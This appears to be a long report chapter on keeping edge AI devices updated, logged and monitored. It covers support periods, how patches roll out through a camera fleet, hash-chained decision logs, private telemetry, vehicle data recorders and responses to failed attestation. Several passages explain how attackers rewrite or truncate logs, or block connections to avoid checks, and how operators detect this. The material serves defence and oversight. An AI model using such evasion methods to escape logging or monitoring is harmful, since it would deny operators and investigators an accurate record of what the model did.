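Support periods determine how long this effort can continue, and buyers often can't find out what they are. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, spent up to three minutes on the web page of each of 184 connected products from different makers. They found no support period or end date for 163 of them, or 88.6 per cent.

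They then spent up to three minutes on a Google search for each product and found information for 43 of the products whose own pages had none. In 30 of those cases, it was elsewhere on the maker's site. The headline figure therefore partly reflects poor web design. After both searches, about 120 products, or 65 per cent, still had no stated period. Two products were advertised with "lifetime" support although the maker's site gave an end date, and security updates for one of them had stopped in 2021.

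The FTC staff chose products largely from reviewers' lists of recommended devices, so obscure brands may well do worse. The staff did not check whether makers kept their promises. A maker that doesn't say how long it will support a product may still support it for years, but neither an operator nor a shop can plan a replacement without an end date.

Kustosch surveyed 993 consumers in five EU countries, and 54 per cent expected updates to last as long as the device. On average, respondents expected every kind of smart device except watches to last more than five years, the usual minimum support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. At least half of the owners of sensors and of smart lighting did not know whether their device still received updates. About 70 per cent of respondents understood that security fixes stop when support ends, but only 12 per cent said they stop using a device at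 that point. The respondents came from an online panel that tends to be younger and more comfortable with technology than the public, so awareness among the public is probably lower.

Most exposed devices are no longer supported, because people keep using them after support ends. Tay and colleagues searched the internet and counted about 1.88 million vulnerable devices past the end of support and 60,800 still supported. They also found that researchers keep discovering flaws in a device after support ends, and that the pace slows only after three or four years.

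The companion apps that people use to control connected devices can also disappear. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) revisited a list of 37,783 Android apps for connected devices that earlier researchers had compiled. Google's app store no longer offered 23,900 of them, and another 8,690 had gone more than two years without an update. Together these make up 86 per cent of the list, but their devices haven't necessarily all lost support, because some makers will have replaced an old app with a new one. If a device gets its updates through its app, losing the app can end updates even if the maker's servers still work.

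### Phones, computers and cars

Automatic updates should prevent many of these failures, though they can deliver only what the maker releases. Such updates are common even on cheaper devices. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) reviewed 200 devices and found that commercial makers generally offer automatic updates and protection against rollback, while open-source firmware usually has neither.

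Google's Pixel phones are a useful test because Google develops Android, makes the phones and controls their updates. *Aftershock* (2026) studied 17 flaws in Linux, the open-source system at the core of Android, that its researchers could exploit on Android. The median time from the original Linux fix to the fix on Pixel phones was 181 days. Measured from the public announcement of the flaw, it was still 149.5 days. Most of the delay came between the fix reaching Google's common version of the Linux core and reaching the phones. These figures understate the exposure because they leave out flaws that had not yet been fixed on Pixel phones.

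Half a year is a long time for one of the best-supported phones on the market, though some routers never got a fix. Other Android phones lag further behind. Google estimated that its update requirement would reduce "strong" verdicts, and the size of that drop suggests that roughly one in seven phones that had previously passed had gone a year without a security update.

Google has tried to get fixes to phones faster by dividing Android into parts. *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) describes how Project Treble separated the main system from the chip makers' code, so that a phone maker can update one without waiting for the other. Project Mainline then made some core components small enough to update through Google Play, like an app, so fixes to them no longer have to wait for each phone maker. The Linux kernel isn't updated this way, which may help explain the long delay on Pixel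 phones.

The evidence for PCs is older, from traffic data that end in 2021. Prakash and colleagues found that computers and phones in that data generally used newer components than smart-home devices did, with one exception that disappeared when they excluded the SmartThings units. This is consistent with years of silent updates on computers, but the data combine PCs with phones and tablets.

Cars have the strictest rules, but there is little public evidence of results. The certificate that UN Regulation 156 requires shows that a carmaker has an update process, but not how many cars are running the new software a month later. An operator would want to compare that figure with its own fleet.

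### The last cameras in the fleet

Averages hide the devices that take longest to update, and those matter most to an attacker looking for an old flaw. A simple calculation for the invented fleet of 100,000 cameras shows why. Suppose a share s of the cameras can never update, and in each month a share p of the others that still need the fix install it. After t months, the number without the fix is

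100,000 × [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ᵗ]

A steady monthly rate is a simplification, but Prakash and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary computers in which installations roughly followed this pattern, starting quickly and then tailing off slowly.

| Months after release | Half update each month | Half update each month, but 10% never can | A quarter update each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 55,000 | 75,000 |
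| 3 | 12,500 | 21,250 | 42,200 |
| 6 | 1,560 | 11,400 | 17,800 |
| 12 | 24 | 10,000 | 3,200 |

If every camera can update, about 1,560 still lack the fix after six months. If 10 per cent can never update, about 11,400 lack it at that point, and nearly all of them will still lack it a year later. At 200 requests a day each, those 11,400 cameras would process about 2.3 million requests a day with the faulty software.

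After one month, the operator would struggle to tell these two fleets apart, because 50,000 and 55,000 are close. It should therefore watch how the number changes after that. If the number falls from 21,250 to 11,400 and then stops, the remaining cameras can't update, and more reminders won't help. If it falls steadily from 42,200 to 17,800, the fleet is still updating, but slowly, and easier installation or a firmer deadline could speed it up.

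The two problems also cost different amounts to solve. If a technician's visit cost 50 euros, reaching 10,000 stuck cameras would cost half a million euros, and some of them might need replacing anyway. The operator would do better to learn first why they are stuck, because a count of old versions does not show which cameras have full storage, which are behind a blocked connection and which the maker no longer supports.

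The maker keeps releasing new versions in the meantime. If it released one every month and half of the cameras updated to it each time, half the fleet would be on the newest version just after each update, a quarter would be one version behind, an eighth two behind, and so on. The operator would always have at least six or seven versions running on a meaningful number of cameras each. It would have to keep approved measurements for each version and test urgent fixes against the older ones.

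None of the studies gives a reliable figure for the share of devices that can never update, so the 10 per cent is an assumption. An operator with cameras in many independent shops could start with it and revise it after the first few releases, but should not assume zero.

### What carries over to AI devices

Much of this record applies directly to AI cameras because, like other connected cameras, they run an operating system with shared libraries, belong to product lines whose older devices the maker may forget, and will eventually lose support. Anyone who takes over a camera through an old firmware flaw can interfere with its AI model, however recent that model is. A maker that updates the AI model every month but not the firmware could therefore report excellent update figures while its cameras remain vulnerable.

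Operators of edge AI models will probably be as reluctant to install updates as hospitals were, and may be more so. Hospital staff worried most about updates that changed how a device behaved. Any retrained model might do that, so a factory that has spent weeks testing one model has good reason to refuse the next.

Large downloads make the patching record worse. On a shop connection of 1 megabit a second, the camera's 2 GB model takes nearly four and a half hours to download, so a camera that may download for only an hour each night would need five nights. Ten cameras sharing that connection would take ten times as long unless one device downloaded the file and shared it with the others. Each extra night is another chance for someone to unplug the camera. Storage is a harder limit, because a camera without room for two models can't keep the old one as a fallback. These problems could increase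 the number of cameras that never update, even among owners who want the new version. The maker can reduce these delays for security fixes by sending them separately from the model, since the firmware takes under seven minutes on the same connection.

A stronger case for optimism is that makers have commercial reasons to update their devices. Customers may notice and pay for a better model, whereas few people choose a router for its next firmware release. A maker that sells a monthly service also keeps earning from old cameras, so it has a reason to maintain them. Microsoft is already planning to replace the language model in Windows, while many of the routers in the firmware study never got a fix for a publicly known flaw.

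These incentives favour the model over the rest of the device, though, and new devices over old ones. A larger model may need more memory than last year's camera has, which gives the maker a reason to sell a new camera instead. Google's memory requirement for its newest phone features already excludes many phones. A maker may also be tempted to bundle a dull security fix with an attractive new model, but the hospital interviews suggest that this would delay the fix.

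**Shared model runtimes**, the software that loads models and performs their calculations, could help or hurt, depending on who maintains them. On Android and Windows, many apps can use a model and runtime that the platform provides. If Google or Microsoft fixes a flaw there, the developers of those apps don't each have to ship a correction. Project Mainline did something similar for other parts of Android, and this is the most promising difference between AI on phones and the connected devices of ten years ago. But a faulty release would also reach every app that uses it at once, so the platform owner has to test it more carefully than a single developer would.

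Cameras and factory gateways often lack such a platform. A maker may copy an open-source runtime into its firmware, adapt it to the chip, and leave it there. The runtime can then go out of date like any other library, and the makers in Chen and colleagues' study kept outdated libraries in two cases out of three. Before buying, an operator should ask which runtime the device uses, who updates it, and whether the maker can replace it without issuing a new firmware version. Even if the answers are good, a fix can exist in shared code for months before a product receives it, as the Pixel figures show.

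Faults in the model itself may prove harder to track than the flaws in these studies. Tay and colleagues could test 566 devices because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and because public databases list the flaws. Those databases have no entry for a model that overlooks people in wheelchairs, and nobody could identify the fault from the model's version number. Two makers might ship the same faulty model under different names without either knowing. An outside researcher could find outdated libraries in a camera's firmware without switching the camera on, but would have to test the model on pictures to discover that it miscounts.

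## Recording what the model does and collecting the records

If a camera keeps a record of its work in real shops, the maker can learn from it that the camera miscounts, which an outside researcher cannot do. The record matters most for faults that no other check catches, such as an approved model that overlooks people in wheelchairs.

### What an entry holds

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance asks security specialists to collect telemetry on the device's security condition, hashes of its firmware and model, attestation results, sensor health, and inference statistics. This telemetry describes a device, such as a camera, over an hour or a day. Investigating a single mistake requires a record of the decision itself, so the guidance also asks for decision logs and tamper-resistant records of the AI's actions and of human interventions.

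The table shows an invented entry from a face-matching camera.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 18,204, at 14:02:11 | Is an entry missing? |
| Firmware, model and instructions | Three hashes | Which version made the decision? |
| Last attestation | Passed at 13:40 | Was there reason to trust the camera? |
| Input | Image, kept for 30 days, and its hash | What did the camera see? |
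| Output and confidence | Person 17 on the watch list, 0.91 | What did the model conclude? |
| Action | Alert to the phone of guard 2 | What happened as a result? |
| Errors and sensor | No errors; lens partly covered | Could the equipment explain a mistake? |
| Human response | Guard dismissed the alert at 14:03 | Did a person catch the mistake? |

The action field needs enough detail to show what the action did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard requires agents to log the action they requested but not details such as the recipient. An investigator who found only "alert sent" in the log would not know which guard received the alert or whom it concerned. The confidence figure also needs careful interpretation, because it is the model's own estimate and can be high when the answer is wrong.

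The hardest choice is how much of the input to keep. An image lets an investigator see what the camera recorded, but it also shows customers. A hash of the image reveals almost nothing about them, but it is useful only for confirming that a saved copy of the image has not been altered. A written summary takes little space, but a model that overlooked a person in a wheelchair will probably leave that person out of its summary too.

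Summaries don't guarantee privacy either. Anthropic's Clio system asks a language model to summarise conversations and leave out personal details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* objects that this protection is heuristic, so nobody can state exactly how strong it is or be sure it will hold as models change. The paper proposes a rival method, but its objection is sound.

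Storage is a constraint only for images. If a text entry takes 1 KB, a camera's 36,600 entries over six months need about 37 MB. With a 200 KB image attached to each, they need 7.3 GB, more than three times the size of the camera's model. Sending all the images from the fleet would require transferring 4 TB a day.

### Making changes to a log visible

An ordinary log is a file that anyone in control of the camera can edit. A hash chain makes edits visible by linking each entry to the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the rule:

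hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous one, and H and ‖ have the same meaning as in the formula for TPM registers. If someone changes entry 500 from "match" to "no match", its hash changes, and so should the hash of every later entry. The chain alone doesn't stop an attacker who recalculates all of those hashes, so a camera would combine it with other measures:

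1. The camera gives each entry the next number in a sequence and adds it to the chain.
2. It signs the new hash with a key in protected hardware.
3. It stores the entry and, when it has a connection, sends all waiting entries in order.
4. The server checks the signatures, the numbering and the link to the last entry it already holds.
5. The server confirms receipt, and only then may the camera delete its copy.

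Once the server holds an entry, an attacker on the camera can no longer change it unnoticed. Entries still waiting on the camera are less protected. A camera that is offline for 30 days accumulates about 6,000 entries. If someone takes control of it on day 10 and can use the signing key, they may be able to rewrite every entry recorded since the last connection.

Some designs prevent this by replacing the key after each entry and destroying the old one, so the attacker can't produce valid signatures for days 1 to 9. This property is called forward integrity, and according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), it protects only entries made before the compromise. The attacker might instead delete the newest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. A counter in protected hardware can expose the deletion because its value no longer matches the last entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*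 (2025) presents XLog, a system with a formal proof that an auditor will detect missing and forged entries on a compromised machine and can still identify the earlier, unaltered ones. No such scheme can ensure that the entries a camera writes after it is compromised are true.

#### A valid chain with missing entries

A log can also lose entries without an attack. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and saves each decision before replying. In one version, Shaw deliberately let the database confirm each save before the entry reached the disk. Over five runs, database crashes erased seven decisions that agents had already received, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still passed verification because the missing entries only made it shorter.

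The version that waited for the disk did much better. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault in 70 runs, with 155,946 requests, and found no reply without a matching log entry. However, some logged decisions had no effect. In 287 cases the requester never got an answer, and in another 4,548 the answer arrived after the requester had stopped waiting. An "alert approved" entry is therefore not proof that a guard received the alert.

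Adding an entry to the chain and saving it took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision when the load was low, and one chain could sustain about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. A single chain for the whole camera fleet would have to accept about 231 entries a second on average. If each camera keeps its own chain, it adds an entry only about every seven minutes, so the time this takes hardly matters. Shaw did not test a loss of power, which is a serious omission for cameras because shop staff unplug them.

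The maker also has to decide what a camera should do when it can't write a log entry, for example because its storage is full. The service in Shaw's study can be set either to refuse the action or to allow it and mark the gap in a separate file. A gap is acceptable for a camera that counts customers. Withholding an alert about a face is probably better than sending one that nobody can later examine, but a system that stops a machine when a worker comes too close should keep working even when it can't write to the log.

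### Events that never reach the log

Zhao separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). No field in a log can reveal an event that the software never recorded. Testing for completeness therefore requires a second record, made by something other than the AI system at a point that every relevant action must pass through.

Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows a confirmation for one email and the mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of one. The three records together disprove the claim. If the approval server had lost its log for that hour, an auditor could not have determined whether a person approved that email.

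A single reliable record can disprove a claim that a device never did something, even if other records are missing, but confirming the claim requires a complete set. For example, an incomplete camera log can prove that the camera sent an alert it should not have sent, but not that it never did.

For the shop, the second record might come from the lock on a door that the camera can open or from the service that delivers alerts to guards. Comparing either record with the camera's log would expose an action that the camera took but did not log. This works only for actions, because when the camera misses a customer, no other machine records the mistake. The nearest substitute for that missing record is a person's occasional count of the queue.

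Who keeps the collected log also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects the integrity of cloud logs but requires customers to trust Amazon, so it doesn't help them in a dispute with Amazon. A shop that blames its camera's maker for a false accusation has the same problem if the maker holds the only copy of the log. Zhao recommends leaving a checkpoint, such as the latest hash in the chain, with another party. One 32-byte hash per camera per day comes to 3.2 MB a day for the fleet, and it gives the other party no information about customers.

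### Private data and outside oversight

Everything so far assumes that the operator may read the log, but many people choose a local model so that nobody else can read what they do with it. Someone who dictates notes about an illness has good reason to want no copy on a company's server, where an employee might read it, a thief might steal it or a court might demand it. Android's AISeal goes furthest in protecting this privacy, as it would let only the final answer leave the protected area.

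There are also strong reasons to collect some records. Gascón and Raykova (2026) argue in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that someone can know a model is running and still know little about how well it works. A translation model may struggle with new slang in one region, or an image classifier may do worse in the lighting common in some places. The person using the model may never notice, and the people it harms, such as a customer whom a guard stops by mistake, may not know that it exists.

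Companies have tried four ways to reconcile the two. Each protects something worth protecting, and each leaves an investigator unable to answer certain questions.

#### Logs that stay on the device

A log kept on the device can hold full detail without routinely exposing anyone's data. WhatsApp users can switch on such a log for Scam Alert. Meta says the log records the outcome of each analysis, whether the app showed a warning, and which model version was used. Users can open the log in their account settings and give it to a researcher or the police after a fraud.

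Aviation has long worked in a similar way. A cockpit voice recorder captures private conversations, and pilots accept it partly because its use is strictly limited. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the recorder as primarily a tool for the authorities that investigate accidents and serious incidents. The guidance treats misuse as a breach of privacy that also damages the airline's safety culture.

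A log kept on the device is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to look at it. Ten thousand phones could each hold a record of the same fault without anyone connecting them. The log also disappears if the owner wipes, loses or destroys the device, and some owners, such as a shop, may want to get rid of it. If another party holds the log's latest hash, an investigator can show that the log once existed but can't recover its contents.

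Some products keep no such log. Google says its scam detection for phone calls neither stores the conversation on the phone nor shares it. This is the most private choice, and it is easy to defend for phone calls because the other speaker has not agreed to be recorded. But if the model warns someone about a genuine call from their bank, nobody can later examine what led to the warning.

#### Counts with added noise

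Operators can answer many questions about a fleet with totals alone. For example, Meta receives noisy counts of warnings and user responses from Scam Alert. Each phone adds up its own events and sends only the counts, at random times and without a device identifier. Meta sees totals only for groups above a minimum size.

The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the published result. In its simplest form, for any possible result,

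P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without your data)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1, the presence of one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times more or less likely.

The required noise grows with the maximum amount one participant can contribute. Suppose each camera reports only whether it made at least one error that day. With ε of 1 and a common type of noise, the total would typically be off by one or two, so the maker could easily see the number of affected cameras rise from 1,000 to 1,100 after a new release. If each camera could report up to 200 errors, the typical noise would be around 280, enough to hide 200 errors across the fleet.

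Systems therefore cap each contribution, but the cap can hide the devices that most need attention. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that automatically sets the cap at about the 83rd percentile of what participants send. If most cameras that report errors report one a day and ten faulty cameras report 20 each, the cap would be about one, and the 200 errors from the faulty cameras would count as ten.

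An investigator can't tell from such totals which device failed or what input it received. The totals also include only what the software detected. When Scam Alert misses a scam, it shows no warning, so neither count changes. Meta can use the totals to estimate how often its warnings are wrong, but not how many scams go undetected.

#### Reading inside a protected server

A count can't tell a developer what people use a model for or whether its summaries are accurate. Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones, addresses this by having a second model read some transcripts where Google's staff cannot. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the process:

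1. The user switches on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. The phone encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of the programs that may process them.
3. A key service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) releases the key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs.
4. A language model with 4 billion parameters sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
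5. The system adds up the topics, adds noise and releases only the totals to Google.

The code is open and the approved programs appear in a public log, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. With the same method, a model could grade the summaries that Recorder writes, which would be closer to real oversight than counting warnings. Google now also trains models for its Android keyboard on such a system, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

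Lagzdin and Ramage report an ε of 1 for each user. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so protecting a user as a whole depends on controlling how often the phone uploads. Someone who contributed ten transcripts to the same total could have a combined ε of up to 10, which is a very weak guarantee. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't verify when Google deletes the encrypted data, that someone could submit invented data, and that the programs' timing or memory use might leak information.

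The hardware is a larger concern because Recorder's system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, which the Mior and Skyfall attacks broke in November 2026. Those attacks require control of the server, which Google has, so the hardware could not support the promise that Google is unable to read the transcripts. Nothing suggests that Google has used such an attack, and AMD is issuing fixes.

Gascón and Raykova's newer design partly solves this problem. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them, and groups of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. A broken TEE would then not expose an individual's data. Google plans to use the design for SafetyCore, an Android service that detects unwanted content. However, the server can only add numbers, so it can't run a model on transcripts.

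Even if every protection holds, an investigator can't trace a total back to the recordings behind it. If the grading model finds that 2 per cent of summaries are badly wrong, the developer can change the summarising model and see whether the figure falls, but can't read the bad summaries to learn what they have in common.

#### Samples that users agree to share

People at the company can read the model's input only when a user shares a sample of it. When a Scam Alert user marks a flagged chat as trusted, the app offers to send WhatsApp the last five messages received in it. The user chooses when to share and knows what is being sent, and the developer gets a real example of an apparent mistake. A hundred such examples are probably more useful than a million counts for working out why a model fails.

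The messages that users share are a poor guide to how often the model fails. Scam Alert asks for messages only after the user rejects a warning, so the sample never includes a scam that the model missed. A fraudster testing the system on their own phone will not share anything. People who agree to share may also differ from those who refuse, for example in language or age.

Consent is harder to arrange for a shop camera. The shop can agree to send images, but the customers in them have not agreed, and a notice on the door gives them little real choice. The maker could limit the sample to images in which nobody is recognisable, but it would then learn little about why the camera matched the wrong face.

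### How many records it takes to see a rare event

Suppose the camera's model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 requests. The chance that n records contain at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

In a fleet that handles 20 million requests a day, a mistake that occurs once in every 100,000 requests happens about 200 times a day. A random 1 per cent sample yields 200,000 records a day. The chance that the sample includes at least one case of the mistake reaches 95 per cent at about 300,000 records, which take a day and a half to collect.

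That holds if the mistakes are spread evenly over the cameras. They often won't be, because a mistake may depend on one type of lens or one shop's lighting. It then matters how the maker chooses the 1 per cent. It could collect one request in a hundred from every camera, or every request from 1,000 cameras. Both give 200,000 records a day. The table shows how long each method takes to reach a 95 per cent chance of including a case.

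| Where the 200 daily mistakes happen | 1% of requests from every camera | All requests from the same 1,000 cameras | All requests from 1,000 cameras chosen anew each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| On ten cameras | 1.5 days | Never, with a 90% chance of missing all ten | 30 days |
| On one camera | 1.5 days | Never, with a 99% chance of missing it | About 300 days |

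If the records come only from a fixed group of cameras and none of the ten faulty cameras is in it, even ten million records will contain no case, so waiting longer doesn't help. Samples based on consent have this weakness because people agree or refuse for a whole device. Taking a few requests from every camera avoids it, but every camera must then take part, including those whose owners would rather not and the 3,000 that are out of contact.

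The maker also has to recognise a case once it has been collected. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 300,000 records would need 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A second model could do the first reading, but if it recognised only half of the cases, the maker would need 600,000 records for the same chance of finding one.

Measuring how common the mistake is takes far more data. An estimate that is probably within 20 per cent of the true rate needs about 100 cases, which means 10 million records, or 50 days of sampling at 1 per cent. The maker can find some faults much sooner by having cameras also keep every request with an error or low confidence, but not faults in which the model is confidently wrong.

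### Data recorders in automated vehicles

Carmakers have already had to settle many of these questions, because investigators need to know after a crash whether the driver or the software was in control. One of the two kinds of recorder now used in cars, the event data recorder, stores a few seconds of physical measurements around a crash. UN Regulation 160, in the text published by the European Union, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's identity, and the date and time from the recorded data. Researchers can therefore use the recordings to study crashes without learning much about who was involved.

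The other kind, a data storage system for automated driving, records what the software did. TRL, a British transport research company, says investigators can use it to establish who was responsible for driving and whether the system followed the correct procedure, such as stopping safely after a fault. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, made it a requirement. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

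For example, the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require the car to log 17 kinds of event, including switching the system on or off, a collision, a failure, an emergency manoeuvre and a request to a remote operator. Each entry gives the date, the time to within a second, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. An ordinary lane change needs an entry only if it happens in the 30 seconds before a more serious event, such as a collision.

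This selection keeps the log small. The rules recommend room for 2,500 time stamps, which they count as six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the storage is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest. A robotaxi that recorded 50 events a day would start overwriting its oldest entries after 50 days unless its maker provided more space.

The rules also require the log to survive a crash of a defined severity and remain readable if the vehicle loses its main power supply. An investigator can read it through a standard socket, and the manufacturer must explain how. When someone retrieves the entries together with the crash recorder's data, the car replaces the time of each event with the number of seconds before the crash and leaves out anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Most shop cameras have nothing comparable, but their makers could copy many of these features at little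 cost.

The rules require adequate protection against manipulation, but not a hash chain, signatures or a copy outside the car. An entry may also give the software version only as an official identification number, which, like the one under Regulation 156, identifies the model less precisely than a hash would.

A broader regulation is close to adoption. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July. The regulation relies less on fixed tests than on the maker's safety case and on monitoring cars in use, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs,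 a site that tracks vehicle rules. Good records will therefore matter more than under the older approach.

The new recorders will also capture more than a list of events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes continuous data on the car's movement and its sensors around a collision. A proposed amendment that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the trigger. Unlike a list of events, images let an investigator compare what the software reported with what was in front of the car.

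Regulators have not agreed on what a near miss is or how recording one would improve safety. A car that fails to detect a cyclist and passes without touching them may record nothing, because its software registered no event. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, experts still wanted to clarify both points at a meeting in March 2026, and in February they had left open whether storage should resist fire.

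The same problem is worse for a shop camera. A car's sensors register a collision even if its driving software misunderstood the scene, so the recorder has a trigger that doesn't depend on the model. A shop camera has no comparable signal when it matches the wrong face or leaves someone out of a count. The trigger has to come from a person, such as a guard who dismisses an alert or a customer who complains, before the camera overwrites the images.

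## Acting on failed checks, silent devices and devices no one manages

An operator that receives attestation results, version reports and logs still has to decide which alarms to believe. Suppose someone has tampered with 100 of the 100,000 cameras in the invented fleet, and the operator's check catches 95 per cent of tampered cameras but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The check raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the 1,094 alarms are real. Investigating them all at 15 minutes each would take 273 hours.

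The usual remedy is a second signal. The table shows what happens if the operator acts only when both signals point to tampering.

| Signals | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Tampered cameras missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check alone | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 5 |
| Plus an equally good, independent signal | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Plus a weaker independent signal (catches 70%, wrongly flags 5%) | 67 | 50 | 57% | 33 |
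| Plus an equally good signal, when half the false alarms have a cause that sets off both | 90 | about 500 | 15% | 10 |

The last row shows why a second signal should be independent of the first. If the maker ships new firmware and forgets to add its hash to the approved list, every updated camera fails attestation. A second hash check will fail for the same reason. A useful second signal comes from a different source, such as the shop's router reporting that a camera has started contacting unfamiliar addresses. The choice of signal also depends on the suspected attack. Comparing queue counts with till receipts could expose a camera that reports false numbers, but not one that counts correctly while attacking other computers.

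A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is plausible even though comparing hashes almost never goes wrong by itself, because other parts of the system cause errors. Google estimated that one tightening of its device verdict would change about 0.4 per cent of results on newer Android phones, and that a new rule about where an app came from would remove about 2.5 per cent of positive licence verdicts. In a fleet of 100,000 phones, those changes could affect about 400 and 2,500 devices respectively, though some of the 2,500 might really be running pirated copies. Faulty hardware can also cause false alarms. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused phone system based on Android, warns app developers that some cheap phones left the factory with broken attestation.

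More frequent checks produce more false failures from random errors. If each hourly check independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing, 21 per cent of healthy cameras would fail at least one check a day. An immediate recheck would clear nearly all of these, but it would not clear cameras that fail because their hash is missing from the list.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends acting immediately on serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and reviewing minor anomalies later so that staff don't start ignoring alerts. It also suggests separate baselines for each class of device. For small organisations, it recommends automatic quarantine after simple triggers such as a new outbound connection or a spike in processor use. If such a rule ran once a day on 20 devices with a 1 per cent error rate, it would wrongly quarantine about one device every five days,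 which a small office could tolerate. The same rule applied to the camera fleet would cut off about 1,000 healthy cameras a day.

### When a device says nothing

Whoever controls a tampered camera can avoid a failed check by blocking the camera's connection. About 3,000 cameras are out of contact on an ordinary day. If half of the 100 tampered cameras also went silent, they would make up 1.6 per cent of the silent group, so silence on one day is very weak evidence of evasion.

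Silence is stronger evidence of evasion the longer it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 shop cameras go silent, 50 of them because someone is evading monitoring, and that 90 per cent of the others return within three days. That would leave about 300 of the others silent, plus the 50, so about one in seven silent cameras would be a case of evasion. Telephoning those 350 shops for five minutes each would take 29 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000.

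The operator can narrow the group further with other clues:

| Clue | Suggests an ordinary fault | Suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Last report | Battery almost empty, or a weak signal | Full battery and good signal, soon after a failed check |
| Nearby devices | The whole shop went silent | One camera went silent |
| Other traffic | None | The camera still uploads counts but sends no evidence |
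| Protected clock on return | It stopped while the camera was supposedly off | It kept running |

The last clue requires a TPM, whose signed evidence includes a count of restarts and a clock that advances only while the chip has power. If a camera comes back online after three days and the owner blames a dead power supply, the clock should have barely moved. If it advanced by three days, the camera was running. The shop's internet connection may have failed instead, which would be innocent, but the camera should then have about 600 new log entries to send.

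A careful attacker can defeat any of these clues. A thief who unplugs the camera leaves the same evidence as a cleaner who does so by accident, so the operator shouldn't make protection depend on knowing why the camera went silent. With a lease, the camera's credentials expire either way. Whatever the camera already holds remains exposed, though. For a lost or stolen device, the Canadian Centre recommends a remote wipe as well as immediate revocation, but a wipe command reaches only a device that connects again. The Centre also recommends encrypting the model for one particular device, which helps more when the thief copies the files to a different machine, provided the device's key remains secret.

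### Responses from a recheck to a shutdown

An operator can respond to a failed check in steps, and each step can harm someone who did nothing wrong.

| Response | What the operator does | Possible harm to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Requests new evidence, perhaps after a restart | A short interruption |
| Restrict | Blocks risky functions and leaves the rest | A customer cannot pay at a till |
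| Withdraw credentials | Refuses access to online services | A camera keeps matching faces against an old watch list, including people the shop has since removed |
| Isolate | Blocks every connection except one for repair | A sensor that detects falls cannot call for help |
| Disable | Stops the model or the device | A blind person loses the phone feature that reads signs aloud |

A recheck takes so little effort that it should nearly always come first. But a pass on the recheck does not prove that the first result was wrong, because an attacker may have restored the approved software in the meantime. The operator should keep the failure on record and look for a pattern.

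A recent dispute in the Netherlands shows how restriction affects customers. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), a page by the anoni.net community, collects reports from people who use GrapheneOS or similar systems. These users say that since an update in mid-October, the bank's app has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service. The app still opens and shows accounts. This restriction is much milder than locking people out of their money, but the community had found no public announcement from the bank by 8 November. Customers who complained received nearly identical letters, and the bank promised only to study support for other systems. The user reports are unconfirmed, but they point to two things an operator can easily provide: a reason for the restriction and a person who can review it.

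Disabling is hardest to justify when the operator can't tell whom it needs to exclude. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Those models ran on servers, so Anthropic could restore access centrally. An operator that disabled 100,000 cameras might have to send a technician to each one that failed to restart.

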